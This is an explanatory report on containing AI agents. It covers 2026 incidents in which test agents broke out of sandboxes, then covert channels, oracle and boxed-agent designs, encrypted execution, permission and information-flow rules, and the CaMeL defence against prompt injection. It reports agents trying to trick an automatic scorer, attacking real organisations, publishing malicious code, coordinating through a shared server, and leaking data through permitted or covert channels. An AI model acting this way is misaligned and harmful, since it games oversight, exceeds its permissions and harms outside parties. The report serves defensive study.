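METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how so many agents came to take part. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them joined an improvised message board on the package server, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack.

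Agents needed no more permission to post on the message board than to install a package, but the board changed what they did. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that began with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. Separate sandboxes would normally limit the harm from one misbehaving agent, but here one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds.

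The two accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them looking online for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to get past. METR's explanation is fairly persuasive because it rests on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But its investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records.

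Impossible tasks were part of the cause. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Similarly, one of the May incidents began when an agent could not open files its task required, because it had no internet access.

Containment that blocks something an agent needs for its job can give the agent a reason to look for a way out. A company that keeps the billing agent from fetching the library it needs should also let the agent report the problem and stop.

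OpenAI later required all work in this research environment to run in small virtual machines, at first blocked all outbound traffic, and removed the package server. This closed the route the agents had used but also took away their normal way of installing software.

### Internet connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task.

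Irregular, an outside testing company, had built all the environments involved. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so Claude did not need to break any barrier.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

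Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor guide to sandboxes in general, because one supplier's mistake caused every case and four of the runs attacked the same company. The first search also missed some records, including those of a seventh run. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other incident as severe.

OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website during tests at Irregular, again because of a connection that should have been closed. Using a specialist supplier did not protect either developer, and because they used the same one, a single faulty environment affected both.

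Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes broken sandboxes from misconfigured ones. A review of recent tests inside Anthropic's own sandboxes found no case of a model breaking the barrier to reach something outside. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though without compromising any outside system.

Anthropic admitted that in the July cases it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks testers to verify before every test that the sandbox is closed, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that the task is possible. These checks take time but don't restrict the agent's tools. Anthropic also paused its cybersecurity tests and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks, which was more disruptive than the checks.

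### Harm through permitted routes

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity test so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents had permission to attack only a simulated network, but the institute identified 19 events in which they went beyond this. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose actions included registering accounts with outside companies and making attack code reachable from the public internet. OpenAI says there is no evidence that the code reached any real system. The institute thinks one possible cause is that it had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

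The file leak from Claude Cowork is a clearer case, because the company had tried to limit where the agent could send data. The network filter worked as designed. It checked that the data was going to Anthropic's own service, which was on the allowlist, and let it through. That service also accepted file uploads to anyone's account, so the data went to the attacker's. Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but now thinks of each entry as granting every function the agent can reach at that address.

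Anthropic fixed this with a second filter that passes only requests carrying that virtual machine's session token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The new filter is inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests. An agent that took full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to tamper with the filter.

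Whoever writes an allowlist has to know what each approved service can do. The site that supplies the billing agent's library may also let visitors publish packages or post comments. If so, a filter that checks only the address lets the agent upload data to the site as well as download the library.

Restricting a sandbox to approved servers may not be enough, because data can travel on from an approved server. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the security startup AIR had found such a leak in Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product. An agent could get an approved server to pass information to an attacker without the sandbox itself contacting the attacker. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, and said that Vercel needed time to work out a fix.

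### Ability and inclination

Whether an agent escapes depends on what it tries to do as well as what it can do. After its own incidents, Anthropic built simulated tests of what its models were willing to do, including tasks that required probing or breaking the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 was the most willing of the tested models to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. In a replica of the incident in which it had published a malicious package, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what these results imply for real systems.

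OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident suggest the same thing. They measured how often models attacked infrastructure outside their task. Running the models with the software and instructions from OpenAI's coding product, instead of a simpler research set-up, could cut the rate by more than 99%. Instructions do not make a model less able to attack, so most of this drop probably reflects a change in what the models tried to do. Conversely, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In a summary of the METR inquiry, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, put GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%.

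Anthropic changed its view of how much the model's inclinations had contributed to Anthropic's own incidents. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had explained away evidence that conflicted with completing its task, and had acted recklessly.

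SandboxEscapeBench scores may also depend on how willing a model is to keep trying. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of runs, far less often than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the outset, and it gave up before using its full budget in 92% of its failed runs, whereas Opus 4.5 never gave up early. Its low score may therefore partly reflect unwillingness, in which case the score understates what it could do if it kept trying.

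A company should build its sandbox to hold a model that tries to escape, even if its own model rarely tries. Prompt injection can make a well-behaved agent act for an attacker. Small chances also add up. If an agent met 100 weaknesses and had an independent 3% chance of exploiting each, it would have about a 95% chance of exploiting at least one.

### Would better engineering have been enough?

McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argued that the Hugging Face incident was mainly a failure of containment, and that decades-old security principles still decide the outcome in such cases. Recorded Future, another security vendor, also blames the organisation more than the technology in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

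Much of the evidence supports them. OpenAI gave many agents the same login for its package server and let a suspicious run continue. On 19 July, agents took control of more of OpenAI's own systems, partly by exploiting a published kernel flaw that the company had not patched. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended.

Even so, some of the escapes are hard to describe as simple mistakes. Running a package server with undiscovered flaws is not an obvious mistake in the way that leaving a published flaw unpatched is, unless the mistake was to let the agents use such a server at all. Better engineering would probably have prevented most of the 2026 incidents, but in OpenAI's case the surest measure was to remove a tool that the agents needed.

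In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is highly critical of OpenAI's security team but doubts that sandboxing is enough. Green points out that the summer's trouble continued into September, when OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had found a way to reach an outside chatbot.

Green's more general worry, quoted by Willison (2026) on a software weblog, is that agents could spread attacks through the channels they share. Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes used a shared store of packages as a message board, leaving instructions that changed what other agents did. Personal assistants could do the same through email, Slack or shared documents, which would be enough for a worm, an attack that spreads by itself. Hidden instructions would take over one agent, which would pass them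 on to the next. Green adds that OpenAI has shown that models will pass on such instructions, although nobody has yet seen such a worm outside a test.

This objection holds even if every sandbox works perfectly. OpenAI could have given each test agent its own package store, because those agents did not need to communicate. Agents that handle messages between people cannot be separated so easily. If the billing agent reads customers' emails to find out who paid twice, its sandbox will not block instructions that another person's agent has written into an email.

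## Limiting what information goes in and out

Even a flawless sandbox has to let some information through, or the agent inside would be useless. The company has to give the billing agent code to work on, and the agent has to return the repaired code. Other containment methods therefore limit what an AI system can learn and what it can send out.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) examined this problem long before there were AI agents. It asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program would not pass the data to the program's owner. A leak is harder to detect than poor work because it usually leaves no evidence in the program's output. If the billing agent's repair fails, customers will complain about their bills, but the agent might copy the customer list without anyone noticing.

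### Covert channels

Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. A looser rule lets the program call others that the customer either trusts or also confines. Under both rules, the program must keep no memory between jobs. Otherwise, it could store the customer's data and give it to the program's owner the next time the owner ran the program.

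Data can still leave a confined program in three ways:

- Through storage that another program can read, such as a temporary file.
- Through a legitimate channel, meaning an output the program is supposed to send. Lampson's example is the bill for the program's services, which could encode a few bits or tens of bits of the customer's data.
- Through a covert channel, which nobody intended to carry information at all. The program could alternate between heavy and light computation, and another program on the same machine could read the message from the changes in speed.

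The package server in the Hugging Face incident worked as shared storage, and the file leak from Claude Cowork used a legitimate channel. Covert channels matter most once a company has closed these easier routes. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

Lampson proposed blocking a covert channel by having the customer decide in advance what goes into it and having the operating system enforce that decision, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. If every job is made to take exactly an hour, its duration reveals nothing, but a five-minute job then takes an hour too. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert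 channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. One idea was to give each program an artificial clock that advances only with the program's own activity, but it was unclear whether this could work, because users can also tell time outside the system.

Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. The protection this gives depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, an eight-hour job could leak 28,800 bits, enough for more than 500 sixteen-digit card numbers. A 128-bit encryption key would leak in about two minutes. The limit applies only to known channels, and Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

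### Oracles and restricted answers

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses ways of controlling an oracle and finds that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. A related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes an oracle as strictly safer than a general AI but "not particularly safe", because it can still manipulate people through its answers and they may come to depend on it.

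Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed restricting the questions as well as the answers. People would ask only what they could eventually find out for themselves. Suppose scientists have two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, and each would take three years to test. They ask the AI which to test first. The answer takes one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and a wrong answer would only delay the cure by three years.

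If exactly one of the cures works, testing them in random order takes 4.5 years on average, so a correct answer saves a year and a half. That benefit is far smaller than what a superintelligent system might offer if it could design a cure. The method also depends on neither option being disastrous. If one cure had a terrible side effect that the scientists had missed, a hostile AI could choose it every time, whereas a coin flip would select it only half the time.

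An oracle that gives *n* yes-or-no answers can send any of 2ⁿ possible messages, so ten answers allow 1,024. A 10-kilobyte repair to the billing program contains 80,000 bits, so it allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ messages. That number is about 24,000 digits long, so no one could examine every possibility in advance.

A short answer can still be useful. Sixteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one line in a program of 50,000 lines, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536. An oracle could therefore point a programmer to the faulty line of the billing program while revealing at most 16 bits, less than a third of the information in a card number. The programmer would still have to write the repair.

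This calculation holds only if the system can choose nothing but the wording of its answers. Suppose it can also choose which of 60 seconds to send each yes or no in. It then has 120 options per answer instead of 2, and ten answers allow about 6 × 10²⁰ messages. To restore the limit, the operators would have to release every answer at a fixed time, which is Lampson's remedy.

Limiting the number of messages does not limit the harm a single message can cause, which depends on what people do with it. If the company asks whether a repair is safe to publish, a false "yes" takes only one bit and could let a harmful repair through.

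*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from a list of permitted answers, none of which could lead to the system's release. To allow more general answers, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. That estimate is the weak point, because people would have to judge what a far more capable system could achieve in a few words.

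Short answers can also combine into a dangerous message. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, since both would gain from an escape. An oracle's reward must also depend only on its current answer, because otherwise the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several questions. Splitting the billing repair into 5-bit answers would produce 16,000 pieces, and nobody could check most of them separately.

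Checking an answer may cost more than asking for it. If an oracle recommends a research project, its users can't judge the advice by funding that project alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for the difference in results, which means the users have to pay for two projects.

### The counterfactual oracle

Some answers come true partly because people believe them. If an oracle names the share that will rise most next week and investors believe it, they may bid up the price. An oracle that is rewarded for accuracy then has a reason to choose answers that influence the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes this incentive by rewarding only answers that nobody reads.

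Suppose the company asks how many customers its billing program will charge twice next month. The oracle gives a number. Usually it shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the forecast. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the forecast from everyone. An automatic scorer waits until the end of the month, compares the forecast with the true number and rewards the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event. The reward is

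*R* = *I*ᴇ · *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *F* is the true number, *o* is the forecast, and *I*ᴇ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best average score for reporting the expected value of *F*. One example is −(*F* − *o*)², which penalises the square of the error.

If the system hides 1% of answers, the oracle's expected reward is 0.01 times its expected score when nobody reads the answer, because it gets zero reward for answers that are read. The factor of 0.01 does not change which answer earns the most. The best answer is the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody sees the forecast. The oracle gains nothing by influencing readers, because it has already shut down with zero reward by the time anyone reads its answer.

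The main drawback is that the oracle gets little feedback. If 1% of answers are hidden, the oracle can learn from only 100 of every 10,000 questions, and the company gets no answer to those 100. At one question a day, the oracle would get feedback once every 100 days on average. Hiding 10% of answers would provide ten times as much feedback but would also withhold ten times as many answers from the company.

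The forecasts can also be wrong when people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If anyone saw the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden, but its error did not go to zero when they were public. For example, if a company would have made 6 without a forecast, the network predicts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8.

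In this example, an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would forecast 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The forecast would be exactly right, but it would have raised the company's profit by 75%. That is more worrying than the counterfactual oracle's error, which results from avoiding this kind of influence.

Users often want that error. If a forecast of 4,000 double charges leads the company to repair its program, there will be fewer double charges than forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about predictions of future risks, and proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. This would avoid withholding real answers, but the method would depend entirely on how the designers build that imagined world.

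The questions must also have answers that an automatic scorer can check. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. The company could ask for a billing repair and score it by running tests, but any program that passed would then earn the reward, even one with a backdoor.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument also assumes that nobody can manipulate the scorer, and that nobody asks a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If someone did ask a second oracle, the first oracle's best answer would take the second's influence into account.

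The counterfactual oracle's most important assumption is that the system pursues the reward its designers specified. If training gave it a different aim, it could pursue that aim through the 99% of answers that people read. A list of permitted answers would still limit what it could send, but the scoring rule would not. The design therefore depends partly on alignment, even though it looks like a form of containment.

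### The boxed myopic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design that combines a physical barrier with a limit on what the system has reason to do. The system, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), is a reinforcement learner, which means it learns which actions bring it the most reward. A sufficiently capable reinforcement learner might find that it could get more reward by seizing control of the reward than by doing its task. Cohen and colleagues therefore wanted power over the outside world to be of no use to BoMAI.

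In BoMAI's set-up, the computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent displays short texts on a screen, and the operator enters replies and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends and any remaining steps earn no reward. The door opens only after that. The agent chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode. Its texts can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when that reward is already final.

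The proposed room consists of a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the computer's memory is wiped and explosives destroy the whole set-up. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford it, and that the operator would face much less risk than a coal miner.

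Even if the room is perfectly sealed, the agent could learn a wrong model of where its reward comes from. One model might treat the reward as the number the operator enters, and another as the number stored in the computer's memory. Both fit the agent's experience equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But under the second model, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into having the memory altered once the operator has left the room.

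BoMAI is biased against models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode, because tracking the room and the outside world should take more memory than tracking the room alone. A model's initial weight is proportional to βˡ, where *l* is the number of memory cells it needs and β is between 0 and 1. A smaller β penalizes memory use more heavily.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. They prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes, but less and less often.

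The proofs need two main assumptions. First, the true model of the world must be among those the agent considers. To ensure this, Cohen and colleagues let it consider every model that a computer could run, which makes BoMAI impossible to build in practice. Second, any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign must need more memory than the true one. As preliminary evidence, they found that successful agents in ten simulated tasks tended to use larger neural networks for larger environments. They do not claim that this settles the matter, and the tasks are much simpler than modeling the whole world. The guarantee also depends on the room and the computer working as intended.

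The theorem gives no bound on how long the agent takes to become safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans. This argument is plausible but much weaker than a proof, and a single bad episode might be enough to cause serious harm.

Critics found other problems, and Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* lists the objections that won prizes. The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for an objection about simulated aliens. One of the possible models might be a fairly short program that simulates a universe whose inhabitants accurately predict the agent's observations for their own purposes. If the agent came to rely on that model, the inhabitants could later feed it false predictions. A design that considers every possible program has to deal with far-fetched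 ones like this, and the theorem gives no protection in the early episodes.

Paul Christiano pointed out the difference between answers that look good to a person and answers that are good. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI would have an incentive to be convincing, but they think people can correct this fault by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. Their view seems too relaxed for answers that people act on. A convincing but faulty billing repair would do its damage after the operator had left the room, and the agent would have had no reason to avoid it.

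The agent might also threaten the operator with harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving. A 2021 follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, restates the main result and still describes BoMAI as impractical.

### Running an AI under encryption

A running computer also gives off heat and radio waves, and it is hard to be sure that neither carries a message. Fully homomorphic encryption could close such channels, because the computer doing the work never has the key and even its results stay encrypted. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* presents the method as a way to let someone else process your data without giving them access to it.

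In 2010, Paul Christiano proposed using this technique to contain a dangerous AI that might be able to design a safe one:

1. The operators encrypt the AI and all the data it needs, and keep the key somewhere else.
2. The AI runs under encryption and produces an encrypted design for a new AI.
3. The operators delete the original AI and run an automatic safety test on the design without decrypting it.
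4. They decrypt only the result of the test, which is one bit. If the design has failed, they decrypt nothing more. If it has passed, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt its output.

As long as the encryption is secure, the running AI has no detectable effect on the world, which is a much stronger guarantee than anyone can give for an ordinary sandbox. If someone without the key could tell from the computer's behaviour what the AI was doing, they could distinguish an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would mean they had broken the encryption.

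The encryption still depends on an unproven mathematical assumption that certain problems are too hard to solve. The key must also stay secret, although the equipment that handles it could leak it in the same physical ways. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes a project that aims to avoid the mathematical assumption, but its encryption schemes need quantum computers. The safety test also has to be right, because if a dangerous design passes, the encryption will only have delayed the harm.

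*FHE can't save us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that computing under homomorphic encryption takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much work as ordinary computing. On the same hardware, one hour of the billing agent's computation would take about six weeks at the lower figure and 114 years at the higher one. These estimates are rough. The post also reports that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds instead of the usual nanoseconds. That is around a billion times slower, far outside the post's own range.

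In the post's most optimistic scenario, better algorithms and special chips might eventually reduce the overhead to 10 to 100 times. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of training a leading model would be more than a company would accept voluntarily. That objection is strongest against encrypting all of training, as the post envisions. But someone might pay a hundred times the normal price to run a finished model on one short, very valuable problem.

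Whoever held the key would also control what might be an extremely powerful system. Several parties could share the key and the computation so that none of them had sole control, but the post estimates that sharing the computation would multiply the computing power required by another hundred or more.

The billing agent would need its code, library and test data inside the encryption from the start, because it could not fetch anything partway through. The company could decrypt the agent's repair once the repair had passed an automatic test. Encryption can close the covert channels, but the repair would still be an ordinary 80,000-bit message that could contain a backdoor the test had missed.

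### Limiting what the AI learns

Lampson's cautious customer gives a program only the data it needs, and the company could do the same by replacing its customer records with invented ones. Even if the sandbox fails completely, the agent cannot leak the real records because it has never seen them. However, the double charges may occur only in unusual cases, such as when two customers share a bank card. If the invented records include no such case, the agent may not find the fault, or may publish a repair that passes every test without fixing it.

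Erasing the agent's memory after each job, as Lampson's rule requires, prevents it from carrying one client's data into work for another. But the agent then has to study the billing program again whenever something goes wrong. Letting it keep notes about the code but not about customers would recover some of the lost time, but someone would have to check what the notes contain.

Limiting what the AI knows about people is harder. An AI that knew its overseers' habits and weaknesses could manipulate them more easily, which is a reason to keep it from accumulating information about them. But a system cannot learn what people value without information about people, so this restriction conflicts with value learning, which Babcock and colleagues consider more promising.

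The same conflict affects the usefulness of an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a low-bandwidth oracle could handle questions whose answers people can recognise as good but can't define in advance. It would need to know enough about those people to predict their reactions, and that knowledge would also help it choose an answer that pleased them for the wrong reasons.

It may be impossible to keep an AI completely ignorant of the outside world anyway. Cohen and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced agent in their sealed room would infer that an outside world exists without ever observing it. Today's language models start out knowing much more than that, because they have learned from vast amounts of human writing before anyone puts them in a sandbox. An operator can hide facts about particular people from such a model, but the model already has general knowledge of human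 psychology.

A company can give an agent general knowledge about people while withholding information about individuals. A billing agent should know that customers dislike being charged twice, but it doesn't need to know which manager approves repairs without reading them. This separation becomes difficult when the task depends on individual preferences. If some customers want a refund and others prefer credit towards their next bill, the agent must learn who wants which to respect their wishes.

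## Limiting what the agent may do, and proving the limits hold

A company can't withhold everything an agent might misuse, because the billing agent needs some customer data and some way to publish its repair. Once a sandbox contains private data and a permitted route out, isolation doesn't control what the agent does with them, so another program has to check each action before it takes effect.

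Pirch and colleagues compare such a program to an operating system's kernel. The model is like an untrusted user, and its tools are like the system calls that a kernel accepts or refuses. A kernel runs with more privilege than the programs it checks, so they can't turn off its checks. Many agents lack this separation. In all four agent systems they tested, the code that controls file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes input.

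### Permission rules

Least privilege is the old security principle that a program should have only the access its current job requires. The billing agent needs to read the billing program but not the payroll, and it may not need every permission for the whole job. Rashidi describes Portico, a system that grants permissions for one subtask and revokes them when the subtask ends. With such a system, the agent could download the library, lose its network access, and only then open the customer records.

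The simplest permission rules are lists. A denylist names forbidden commands and allows everything else. Rashidi cites an automated search for ways around 1,709 denylists published on GitHub, which found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. An allowlist is safer because it blocks anything its author forgot to list, but this also makes it block more legitimate work.

Neither kind of list changes with what the agent has already done. Kim, Trampert and colleagues point out in *Flowsh* (2026) that fetching a public web address is usually acceptable unless the address contains confidential data. For the billing agent, a request to the library's site is routine before the agent reads the customer records, but could leak them afterwards. A fixed rule has to allow both requests or forbid both.

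An agent can also do unwanted things within its permissions. Rashidi cites measurements in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. None of the enforcement systems in Rashidi's review dealt with mistakes by the people who write the rules.

### Rules about where data came from

Information-flow control labels data and restricts where data with each label may go. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality rules, which keep sensitive data from anyone not authorised to receive it, from integrity rules, which keep untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted input.

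When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes on the restrictions of both. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. Only the people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

In the billing repair, the library's files are untrusted and the customer records are confidential. Anything the agent writes after reading both is untrusted and confidential. A strict policy would therefore stop the agent from sending it outside the company or publishing it without approval.

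Labels accumulate as the agent works and restrict more and more of what it does, a problem researchers call label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in groups of 5 to 20 agents. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after exposure to it. Dividing a task among more agents lowered this share, but in some layouts the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. Labels still spread even in an ideal layout, where agents communicated directly and only when the task required it. The simulation used no language models, and a tool call with a sensitive label can still succeed, so these results do not show how many real tasks would fail.

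Keeping an agent useful sometimes requires removing a label, for example after confirming that a summary contains no customer data. Whoever or whatever makes that decision becomes part of the trusted base.

### How CaMeL works

In an ordinary agent, one model reads everything and chooses every action, so one untrusted file can affect every later decision. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, proposed dividing the work between two models, an idea that Willison had described in 2023. Their system is called CaMeL. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), it works like this:

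1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a Python program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's output in a variable. The privileged model does not see the contents.
3. When the program needs to extract something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which can return a value but cannot call tools.
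4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may receive it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against the security policies and blocks it if it would break one.

Suppose the library's release notes contain a hidden instruction to email the customer records to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the notes, so it cannot follow the instruction. The quarantined model might try to, but it has no email tool. It can at most return a false value, such as the wrong version number, and the policies then have to limit how that value is used.

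Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can follow only a plan determined in advance by trusted information. Untrusted data can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes. If the plan is to install an older version of the library whenever the notes report a problem, an attacker can get the older version installed by reporting a problem in the notes.

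### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo, a widely used test of defences against prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, banking, Slack and travel, and 35 attacker goals. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks and keeps task performance comparable, but later tests found a much larger drop in task performance.

In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, which applies permission rules to tool calls, completed 59, but at least 20 attacks succeeded against it. The SecureClaw system also completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) also compared CaMeL and Progent, using GPT-4.1. Under attack, CaMeL completed 37% of the user's tasks and Progent 70%. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against CaMeL and 5.4% against Progent.

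CaMeL's advance planning and its security policies each reduce the agent's capability. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, so their results show the loss from planning alone. They also divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents under one orchestrator, but this alone barely changed average performance.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
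|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% |

The figures for Fable 5 leave out 52 tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues counted as refused. The two strongest models lost the least, which suggests that planning will reduce performance less as models improve. The pattern is not perfectly regular, since on AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost about 5 percentage points and Fable 5 lost 21.

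Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds the fault in an unexpected file can open that file, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for the possibility. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that such plans grew to an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches when the agent had to operate a computer, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. CaMeL would therefore suit a monthly billing report, whose steps are always the same, better than a repair.

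CaMeL's policies also reduce how many tasks it completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With the policies on, it completed the task in 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as without them.

### Gaps in CaMeL's guarantee

CaMeL's design gives strong reasons to think it is safe, but nobody has proved that the whole system is secure. Garby and colleagues found two ways secrets can leak past its tracking. The interpreter can fail to record that a value depends on a secret when the secret determined which part of the program ran. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop outside the part of the system that tracks data, so the pattern of failures can reveal a secret bit by bit.

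The guarantee also depends on how tightly the plan restricts the agent's actions. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In some runs without policies, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a plan that could call any tool the file named. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions while the agent still followed its plan.

CaMeL agents have another weakness when they work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and a hidden instruction in the database caused one agent to email the data to an outsider as well. The orchestrator had treated the database text as untrusted, but it included that text in its message to the next agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that in any hierarchy with at least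 two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change the plan, assuming that agents can pass any tool's results to any other agent.

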